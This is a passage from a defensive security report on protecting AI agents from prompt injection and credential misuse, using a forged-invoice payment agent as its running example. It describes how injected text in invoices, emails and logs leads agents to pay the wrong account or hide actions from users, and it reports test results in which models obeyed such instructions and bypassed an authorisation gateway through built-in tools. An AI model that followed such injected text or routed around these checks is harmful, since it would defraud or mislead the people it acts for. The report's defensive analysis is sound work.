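In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent supplies the hostile text. The invoice is an example of indirect prompt injection, where the text arrives in material the agent reads while working for someone else. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker needs no access to the conversation between the user and the agent. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will find it, such as an email, web page or database record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

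The user may not notice a successful attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) in which most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The agent's record of tool calls would reveal this, but such records are often too long for people to check.

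An attack can also closely resemble the task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that pursue a fixed, separate goal with ones that seek a nearly correct result, such as an event announcement with the wrong starting time. All seven models tested were more vulnerable to the second kind. On language tasks, 3.2% of the fixed attacks succeeded within three tries against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, compared with 36.7% of those that sought a nearly correct answer. The forged invoice works the same way, because the agent pays the right amount for the right order but to the wrong account.

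### How often attackers succeed

The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and some attack strategies worked across several model families, so an attacker could practise on one model before trying another.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned the best attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic published results from it in September 2026. Other studies tested agents in different settings. *APEX-Harm* (2026) covers shared office workspaces, and its attacks include harmful scripts as well as hidden instructions. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) used one fixed text against eight agents. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, and *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gave coding agents control of robot arms.

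| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% on one try, 4.8% within 15 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% within 15 |
| *APEX-Harm* | Claude Opus 5 | 8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33% |
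| *Where You Inject Matters*, one of three domains | GPT-5.6 | 0.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% |
| *INFUSE* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% |
| *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, indirect injection | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | 82–91% |

These rates aren't comparable across tests, and the same model can do very differently in two of them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure, which implies that fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded. In a study with a robot arm, GPT-6 Sol obeyed more than four in five attacks. The models in that study acted on instructions hidden in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of device software, even when these contradicted what the agent could see. None refused a task or asked for confirmation.

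The measured success rate also depends on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 tries for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic later reported 4.8% for the same model on a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks. The headline refers to a separate test, in which Anthropic's browser agent, with its extra protections, resisted attack in all 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but it applies only to those scenarios and that product.

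Low rates can also have causes unrelated to how well an agent resists attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% in *INFUSE* only because a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent can also resist an attack but fail to finish its task. Haiku 4.5's success on legitimate tasks fell from 75% to 53% under attack, so a fraudster who can't redirect a payment may still be able to stop the agent from paying anyone.

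For the invoice agent, the most relevant part of the Gray Swan benchmark is probably tool use, where none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Its failures were mostly in tasks where it operated a computer screen. But invoices arrive in large numbers and sending one costs almost nothing. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

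`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With *p* at 0.1%, Fable 5.1's overall rate, this gives 1.5% for 15 attempts and 63% for a thousand. The measured rate for 15 attempts was 1.0%, so the attempts may not be fully independent, and the true rate for a thousand may be below 63%. That rate would still be too high for an agent that can send any amount to any account.

### The confused deputy

Programs had this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers shared a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics. They could also give it the name of a file for saving debugging information. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

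The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and couldn't specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a way for it to choose, which Hardy compares to switching hats. But some programs needed authority from more than two sources, and files weren't the only things that required permission.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify something and give their holder permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a reference to the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no reference to it to give.

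The invoice agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the fraudster supplies an account number and the company supplies the authority to pay. A delegation token, like one of Hardy's hats, shows whether the agent is acting for itself or for a clerk, but the fraudulent payment can go through in either case. A capability would work better. When the company approves order 4471, its purchasing system could give the agent a reference that allows one payment of up to $840 to the account on file. The account number in the forged invoice would then have no effect.

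However, Hardy's compiler followed fixed code and would always have used the right reference for each file. A language model chooses among the references it has. If the agent holds fifty references for fifty open orders, hostile text might persuade it to use the wrong one and pay for an order early. The fraudster would gain nothing unless one of the accounts was theirs, but the company could still pay for goods it hadn't received.

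### Theft and misuse

A manipulated agent can do harm with a credential in two ways. It can give the credential away, for example by copying a token into an email, so that the attacker can use it from another computer. Or it can keep the credential and use it as the attacker wants. The usual protections work much better against theft than against misuse:

| Protection | If somebody steals the credential | If the agent misuses it |
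|---|---|---|
| Binding it to a key | The thief can't use it without the private key | No effect |
| Narrow scope | The thief can do only what it permits | The agent can do only what it permits |
| Short life | The thief soon loses access | Little effect, because the agent gets a new one |
| Hiding it from the model | The model can't reveal it | No effect |

Key-binding does not prevent misuse, because the agent has the private key and signs the request itself. If the signature also covers the account number, it protects that number from tampering on the way to the payment service, even when the account belongs to a fraudster.

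Short-lived credentials have little effect because a payment takes only seconds. They do help if the company discovers the manipulation and stops issuing them to the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu's system has a faster method. It checks a kill switch before every action, so an administrator can stop a running agent at its next step without waiting for a credential to expire.

Narrow scope is the only one of these protections that limits both kinds of harm. A token that works only at the payment service can't expose the order database, whoever uses it. But the agent's job is to pay invoices, so its scope must include payments. Only a rule about which payments it may make would block the fraudulent one.

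### Keeping credentials away from the model

In the July draft of AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues address theft by forbidding the language model any access to the agent's credentials or to those the agent needs for tools and services. A model that has no access to a key can't reveal it, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so.

A company could easily break this rule by accident. Even if it keeps the key out of the model's instructions, a tool might include the key in an error message, which the agent's program then feeds back to the model. Giving the agent a terminal on the machine that stores the key also breaks the rule.

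A credential broker makes the rule easier to follow, because it keeps the credentials somewhere the agent can't reach. With a broker, the agent would pay a bill like this:

1. The agent sends the broker a request to pay $840 for order 4471. Where the payment key would normally go, it puts only a name, such as `payments-key`.
2. The broker checks who is calling, for example from the agent's SPIFFE certificate.
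3. It checks whether this agent may make payments at all.
4. It checks the details, including the amount and the account.
5. If everything is in order, it replaces the name with the real key and calls the payment service.
6. It returns the result to the agent without the key.

Verified identity matters in step 2 because without it, any program that could reach the broker could use the company's payment key. It also means the agent doesn't need a password for the broker, which would be another bootstrap secret. Oswal and Cadeddu advise taking the identity from the encrypted connection rather than from a field in the request, where the agent could write any name.

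The broker has to run outside the agent's reach. Oswal and Cadeddu consider putting such checks in the agent's own program, as many developers do, the weakest arrangement, because a fault in the program can also disable the checks. For agents that write software, Project Navi (2026), a company that answered NIST's request for comments, proposes separate containers for the untrusted agent, a broker, and a runner with higher privileges.

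A broker also has drawbacks. Every action has to wait for it, and if it refuses requests whenever it can't reach a decision, a breakdown stops all payments. It also holds the keys for many services in one place, so an intruder who takes it over gets all of them.

### aiAuthZ: a broker that also identifies the user

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls and can also broker credentials. Unlike most such systems, it verifies the person behind each request as well as the agent's program.

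Each user has a secret key. When a clerk sends the agent a message, the clerk's software uses this key to compute a code from the message, the clerk's name, the session, the time and a random number. The gateway checks the code and rejects any message that is more than five minutes old or reuses a random number. It then records the clerk as the session's current user. Each tool call must include the ID of the latest verified message, and the gateway applies that user's permissions. If an email in the agent's inbox says that the finance director has approved something, it has no effect, because it doesn't have a code made with the director's key.

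The gateway then applies rules about who may use a tool, what details a call may contain (such as file paths, web addresses and recipients) and how often anyone may make it. It forbids any tool not listed in the rules. It also records every decision in a log where each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that later changes can be detected.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, files and a terminal. Each model faced each attack five times and failed that attack if it tried the dangerous action even once. Claude Fable 5 resisted all eight attacks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, each resisted four. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each resisted only three.

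With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool. The test identified the caller as someone other than the agent's owner, and the rules reserved every dangerous tool for the owner, so the gateway was bound to block these calls, as Kodathala acknowledges. The result still shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model, so a company could switch to a more easily manipulated model without exposing those tools.

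A content-safety classifier, a model that looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the eight attacks. The other four looked like ordinary requests but came from people who had no right to make them. A filter for harmful content therefore can't replace authorisation, but this result doesn't show how well a detector built for prompt injection would do.

Longer logs also made some models easier to mislead. Kodathala hid a single instruction in a harmless log, telling the model to send out data. DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token here is a piece of text, roughly a short word), but followed it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. The gateway's decisions didn't change with length, because it checks the call and not the surrounding text. It blocked all 12 attempts by the five models in this test.

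### When knowing the user helps

Kodathala also compared the full design with two simplified versions on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*. The full design blocked all nine. The version with rules on the details of a call but no check of the user blocked four. The version with only delegation tokens, in the style of Prakash's AIP, blocked none, although their designers intended them for use with separate rules. Kodathala wrote both simplified versions, so the comparison shows what each component contributes, not how the original products perform.

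In the five cases that only the full design blocked, an attacker posed as someone with more authority and asked for an action the real owner was allowed to take. Rules that don't depend on who the user is would have to allow that action for everyone or for no one.

The forged invoice is different because the clerk did ask the agent to process the day's invoices, so the fraudulent payment goes out under the clerk's own authority. Kodathala tested a similar situation with the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway had a list of known payees and blocked all seven calls that the injected text caused, including payments to the attacker and two password changes. The protection came entirely from the list, and Kodathala notes that any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

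The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models tested. Without the gateway, neither Fable 5 nor Gemini 3 Flash had completed any of the attacker's goals in 20 trials each. A broker is probably still worth the trouble for payments, even with a resistant model, because 20 trials with a known attack are weak evidence about rare failures, and one failure could be expensive.

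### Ways around the gateway

The gateway controls only the calls that go through it. When Kodathala connected it to two existing agent programs and left their built-in file, terminal and web tools on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies. A checking program can warn about overlapping tools, and the company can run the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to use the broker, because a tool that bypasses it has no key.

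Two secrets remain outside the broker. The agent's program logs in to the gateway with a service token, and each user's software holds a key that identifies the user. A SPIFFE certificate could replace the service token, but somebody still has to deliver the users' keys. The gateway also holds a copy of each user's key, so whoever runs it could forge a clerk's message. A court might therefore not accept the gateway's log as proof that a clerk sent a message, even if the company does.

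The reported delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds covers only the decision, not the network trip to a separate machine. It is negligible next to a call to the language model, which took between 1 and 12.5 seconds.

### Permitted but harmful requests

The main objection to brokers is that they carry out any request the rules allow. If the rule is "the invoice agent may pay up to $5,000", the broker will add the payment key to the fraudster's request and send it. The fraudster gets the money even though the agent never sees the key.

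One defense is to write rules about the details of each request. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that what an agent may do within a service, such as which recipient it may email or what amount it may move, usually matters more than whether it may use the service at all. For order 4471, the broker could compare the account with the supplier file and the amount with the purchase order. The agent must not be able to change the records used in these checks. If it can update the supplier file, an agent misled by the forged invoice could change the account there first and then request a payment that passes every check.

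If the company uses transaction tokens, the server that issues them should likewise look up the account number in the supplier file and accept only the order number from the agent. Otherwise the server would sign the fraudster's account number.

Human approval can cover cases that the rules don't foresee. The broker could hold a first payment to a new account until the finance director confirms it, instead of refusing it as in Kodathala's test. As with any approval, the director should see the payment details from the server, not the agent's description of them.

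Another approach is to keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. Kodathala describes CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, which turns the user's request into an explicit program before the agent reads any outside material. For the clerk's request, the program might be "read the invoice, find the order, compare the amounts, pay the supplier". The invoice can supply values for these steps but can't add a step, such as changing a password. An invoice can still do harm if the program takes the account number from it, so CaMeL also restricts which tool calls the agent may make with such values.

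This suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. It is harder to apply when the agent has to choose its next step based on what it reads, such as a supplier's email explaining why a delivery was split in two. Kodathala also objects that CaMeL enforces its rules within the agent's own environment. He hasn't tested the two systems against each other, so it isn't clear how much extra protection a separate machine provides.

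Spotlighting, a weaker form of separation, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. It didn't help in Kodathala's banking test, where Gemini 3 Flash made the attacker's payment in 2 of 20 trials with spotlighting and in none without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to rely on marking alone.

Anthropic uses two filters in its coding agent, Claude Code. One checks the results of tool calls for hidden instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both. A company can use filters like these alongside a broker that compares two account numbers. Filters can catch attacks that no rule anticipates, but they make mistakes, whereas the broker gives the same answer every time.

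Some harmful requests would pass all of these checks. An agent could split a large payment into several that each stay below the limit. A dishonest supplier might deliver half an order and include text in its delivery note that persuades the agent everything arrived. The agent would then pay the right company the agreed amount, to the account on file, even though half the goods never came. To prevent this, the payment service would need to check the warehouse's own records of what arrived, because the agent's judgement would rest on the supplier's text.

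## What survives if the agent's code or its host is hostile?

A forged invoice misleads the invoice agent but leaves its program and machine intact. An intruder could go further and alter the program, or take over the machine or the signing server that issues identities. In the trust model published by SPIRE's makers, Feldman and colleagues treat workloads such as the invoice agent as fully untrusted, trust the helper on each machine somewhat more, and trust the signing server most. SPIRE should therefore contain a hostile invoice agent, but it offers little protection against a hostile signing server.

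| What the attacker controls | What the payment service can still rely on | How far the damage spreads | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent's code | The registered program is calling | Everything the invoice agent may do | Narrow permissions and signed builds |
| One of several agents that share an account | Some program in the group is calling | Everything the shared name may do | An account for each agent |
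| Code that the agent adds after the check | The request comes from the agent or something it started | Everything the invoice agent may do | Running new code without an identity |
| The host | The caller has a key from a machine that may run the agent | Every program running on that machine or registered to it | Few programs per machine |
| SPIRE's helper on the host | The same as for the host | Every program registered to that machine, running or not | Narrow parent IDs |
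| The SPIRE server or its registrations | Somebody with the server's authority approved the caller | The whole trust domain | Separate trust domains |

### Harmful code under a valid name

Suppose an intruder adds a few lines to the invoice agent's source code that copy every invoice to an outside address, and the company deploys the new version. It runs in the same namespace under the same service account, so SPIRE gives it the usual certificate. The payment service correctly concludes that the registered invoice agent is calling, but the name is no longer evidence of how the agent will behave. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the log would then accurately record a compromised agent making permitted requests.

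The intruder's code still can't pass itself off as the payroll program, because SPIRE gets its facts about a process from the kernel and Kubernetes, and the code can't change those facts from inside its container. The damage is therefore limited to what the invoice agent is allowed to do and where it is allowed to connect. Podala Narasimha proposes a design that assumes the attacker has full control of the agent. Containers in this design can reach only the cluster's name lookup, a gateway that checks tool calls, and the model provider, so sending invoices straight to an outside address would fail.

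### What a signed build proves

Build signing makes it harder for altered code to get an identity. The build system turns source code into a container image and signs the image's digest, which is a hash of its contents. It can also sign a provenance statement recording the source code and build process that produced the image.

The company can check the image's signature before the image starts or before the program gets an identity. Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules in Kubernetes clusters, does the first. It blocks images signed with the wrong key and can check provenance from GitHub's build service. For the second, Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a helper that identifies which image a program is running and fetches its signatures. Teleport's issuing service can then require a valid signature before it grants an SVID.

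SPIRE has a similar verifier, which turns the details of a valid signature into selectors, according to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev. An operator could therefore register the invoice agent as an image signed by the company's build system and running under the right account. Unlike an entry based on one image's fingerprint, this entry wouldn't have to change with every release.

Rules that must match one exact image should use its digest, not a tag such as `invoice-agent:stable`. According to SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, a tag can refer to a different image after somebody uploads a new one under it.

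A signature shows where an image came from, but it doesn't show whether the code is harmless. In the Klue theft, the attacker used a stolen token to insert code into Klue's own service. If a change like that goes through the normal build, the build system signs it like any other. With provenance, investigators would at least know which version of the source code to examine.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its prompt and the descriptions of its tools. Oswal and Cadeddu count these as dependencies and note that existing provenance frameworks don't cover them. A company can put its prompt file in the signed image but, as with hardware measurements, this doesn't work for a model that another company hosts or for tool descriptions that the agent downloads from an outside MCP server.

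Podala Narasimha suggests a partial defense against malicious changes to tool descriptions. When the company approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of its description. If the server later sends a different description, perhaps one that tells the agent to include a secret in its requests, the gateway blocks the server until someone reviews the change. However, the hash would still match if the server changed what the tool does but kept the description.

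### Several agents under one account

Unit 42 gives an example of a SPIRE registration that matches every container in a cluster's default namespace that runs under the default service account. If the invoice agent and the holiday-booking agent both run that way, they get the same SPIFFE ID. An intruder in the holiday-booking agent can then send payments, and the company can't tell from the payment log which agent sent them. If the company blocks the shared ID, it stops both agents.

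Separate accounts solve these problems for different agents, though not for several copies of one agent.

### Code and helpers that arrive later

SPIRE's helper checks the invoice agent when the agent connects, and sends renewed certificates over the same connection. If the agent downloads and runs new code an hour later, it is still the same process in the same container. The signature on its image is also still valid, because it covers the image and not what the process has since loaded into memory.

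A script that the agent starts in its own container can usually get the same certificate. A stricter selector, such as the path of the program file, might exclude the script, but a hostile agent already has the private key and can give it to anything it starts.

The better solution is to run new code in an environment with no identity. In Podala Narasimha's design, each session gets a temporary container with no service account token and normally no access to the outside network. Monitoring software in the kernel stops any process in the container that tries to open a token file. A second agent that needs its own permissions should run under a separate account.

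### Containers, small virtual machines and separate hosts

These measures work only if the agent can't break out of its container. Containers on one machine share its kernel, and a single kernel flaw can let a hostile program take over the machine. Feldman and colleagues consider an intruder in a workload to be only one or two attacks away from controlling the host.

Two common tools add another barrier. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the program's kernel requests, which slows down software that makes many of them. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. With either tool, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw must still get through another layer, although that layer can have flaws too.

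Google's managed Kubernetes service offers gVisor, and Microsoft's offers small virtual machines based on Kata. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's service had no managed equivalent in late 2026, so customers had to install and update one themselves.

A separate host is the strongest of these options and usually the most expensive. If an agent breaks out of its container on a separate host, it finds no other program's keys and has to attack other machines over the network. A company might reasonably give the invoice agent its own machines and let less powerful agents share the rest.

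No form of isolation limits what a hostile agent does with its own credentials. The invoice agent can send a payment just as easily from a small virtual machine as from an ordinary container.

### Control of the host

Unit 42 tested what an intruder with root (full administrative control) can do on a Kubernetes machine that runs SPIRE. The researchers changed records that the helper relies on, so it misidentified their process as another program and gave them that program's identity. They released a tool, Spooffe, that lets defenders use this technique to collect the identities of all the workloads on a machine. They had not seen attackers use the technique.

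Updating SPIRE wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because the helper has to rely on what the kernel reports. Someone with root can also read keys directly from memory. The payment service then receives a valid certificate from an intruder and logs the intruder's actions as the invoice agent's. The intruder can't use that machine to get the identities of programs registered only to other machines.

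Unit 42 advises companies to assume that root on a machine gives access to every identity assigned to that machine. It recommends restricting root access and forbidding privileged containers, which have extensive control over the host. It also recommends relying less on weak selectors, but this probably helps more before an intruder has root than after, because an intruder with root can deceive the helper into attributing another program's properties to the intruder's process.

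Segat cites an experimental plugin that would let SPIRE issue identities to a machine only while it passes Keylime's checks. Keylime is an open-source system that checks a machine's start-up and running software with the help of its security chip. SPIRE would stop issuing new certificates once Keylime noticed a change, but an intruder could use existing ones until they expired. A trusted execution environment could keep the agent's key from the host, as long as the hardware withstood attack.

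### Control of SPIRE's helper

An intruder who controls the helper, with or without root on the machine, can get the identities of programs that aren't running as well as those that are. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) explains that the helper loads the identities of all the workloads its machine may host so that it can keep working if the server fails.

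The parent ID in each registration limits how many identities a captured helper can supply. Suppose a company has 20 machines and registers 40 programs to run on any of them. A captured helper can then supply all 40 identities, even if its machine runs only three of the programs. If the company divides the machines into four groups and registers ten programs to each, the intruder gets only ten identities.

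The helper also gives programs the trust bundle that they use to check other services. An intruder could add a key to the bundle and set up a fake payment service that the invoice agent would accept. Programs on other machines get their bundles from other helpers and would still reject the fake service.

Feldman and colleagues note that SPIRE's helpers have no connection to each other, so capturing one doesn't directly give an intruder access to the next. Operators can undo this protection by letting the helpers accept network connections, for example to report performance figures. A flaw in that feature could let an intruder move through all of them.

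Some other programs have much of the helper's power. SPIRE's Delegated Identity API lets an approved program get identities for workloads that the helper can't check directly. According to SPIFFE, the approved program can by design impersonate any workload whose identity it obtains. It can also tell the helper which selectors a workload has, and the helper accepts them without further checks. The newer, experimental Broker API is safer because the approved program only points to a workload and the helper determines the selectors itself.

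### Past flaws in SPIRE

These limits also depend on SPIRE enforcing them correctly, which it has not always done. NVD's *CVE-2021-27098*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that could let a valid helper get a certificate for a program outside its allotted set. An intruder on one machine could then impersonate programs that weren't registered to run there.

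Other flaws affected how machines prove themselves to the server. Cappos and colleagues did not analyze this step and assumed that operators set up each helper's identity by hand. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-27099*, an attacker who controlled a tag on an Amazon machine might have been able to get any SPIFFE ID in the trust domain if the company ended its machine names with that tag.

Two more serious flaws came to light in 2026, both of which let an attacker get the identities assigned to a machine without breaking into it. NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.6*, a copy of SPIRE's release notes from April, describes one that let an attacker who controlled any machine in Amazon's cloud impersonate any other there. NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.15.1* describes the other, fixed in May, which let an attacker impersonate any virtual machine in Azure. The April release also fixed a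 fault that could let several machines enrol with one single-use join token if they tried at the same moment.

SPIRE's server has had a request-forgery flaw of the kind attackers use against metadata services. NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.13.4* describes how an attacker could make the server contact an address the attacker chose and return the start of the reply. NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.3* covers a fix for another flaw, which let resumed connections skip the check against the current trust bundle. A company that had just removed a stolen signing key from the bundle might therefore not have shut out everyone who relied on that key.

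SPIRE's developers have fixed all of these flaws, but companies are protected only if they install the updates. The cluster of fixes in early 2026 may only mean that more people were examining the software. The fixes also show that removing stored secrets moves some of the risk into the code that checks the evidence.

### Control of the server or the registrations

In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)* (2020), Cappos and colleagues ranked possible attacks on SPIRE by multiplying participants' median scores for impact and likelihood. Nine of the ten highest-ranked attacks followed from SPIRE's design and needed no software flaw. The top four came from a hostile server, which can sign an identity for anyone.

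Feldman and colleagues recommend storing the signing key in a key management service, which may use special hardware. This can stop an intruder from stealing the key, but the intruder can still get certificates signed while they control the server. An alternative is to require several parties to approve each signature, which Cappos and colleagues considered too complex for the benefit.

An intruder could also attack without the key by changing the registrations. Feldman and colleagues warn that someone who controls the server's database could register a program on any machine and add keys to the trust bundle. The company should therefore guard the database and the right to edit registrations as closely as the server. Feldman and colleagues also strongly recommend running the server on separate hardware from ordinary workloads, because a program that escapes its container could otherwise reach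 it.

The damage stops at the edge of the trust domain. If the company gives its payment systems their own domain, an intruder who takes over the server for office software can't issue the invoice agent's certificate. Feldman and colleagues also suggest recording every certificate in a tamper-evident log, as public certificate authorities do for websites. The log could reveal a false certificate that nobody had requested, but it wouldn't prevent one from being issued.

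Once an intruder controls the payment domain's server, the payment service's rules may fail too. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on file doesn't help if the intruder can pose as the purchasing system and change the file. Protection then has to come from outside the domain, for example from the finance director's approval through a separate login or a limit set by the bank.

### When nobody can list an agent's actions in advance

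Podala Narasimha argues that a company can use identity to contain even a hostile agent if the company checks every route by which the agent can act. Revoking the agent's identity would then stop it from acting, even if its program keeps running. The paper tests this only by reasoning through four scenarios and reports no measurements. It also acknowledges that some harm would remain, because a hostile agent can still write misleading summaries or take permitted actions at the wrong time.

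The opposing argument is that permissions work only if somebody can say beforehand what a program should do. According to Oswal and Cadeddu, this isn't possible with agents, because the model chooses a tool and fills in the details when it makes the call. Their own system still relies on workload identity, although a name limits nothing without a rule attached to it. The system refuses any type of action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, and an operator can then decide whether to allow that type in future.

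The objection is strongest when one permission covers many actions. If a coding agent may run any terminal command, a separate name mainly helps establish which agent did the damage, and isolation has to limit that damage. The invoice agent's model might also generate almost any request, but the payment service offers only a few operations, and the company can define an acceptable payment in advance. Identity and narrow rules can therefore limit most of the damage from the invoice agent, provided the intruder has taken over only the agent.

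Identity is less reliable for assigning blame. An intruder with root can act under the name of any program registered to the machine, so other services' logs may attribute the intruder's actions to several innocent programs. Even a correct name doesn't show why an agent misbehaved. Oswal and Cadeddu consider it an unsolved problem to tell whether the model chose badly, somebody manipulated a tool description, or an attacker compromised a dependency.

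They also think checks inside an agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and no outsider will need proof of what it did. That may be true if mistakes are the only concern. An intruder who can alter the program can also remove its checks, so even a short list of allowed actions is safer if the service that carries out those actions enforces it.
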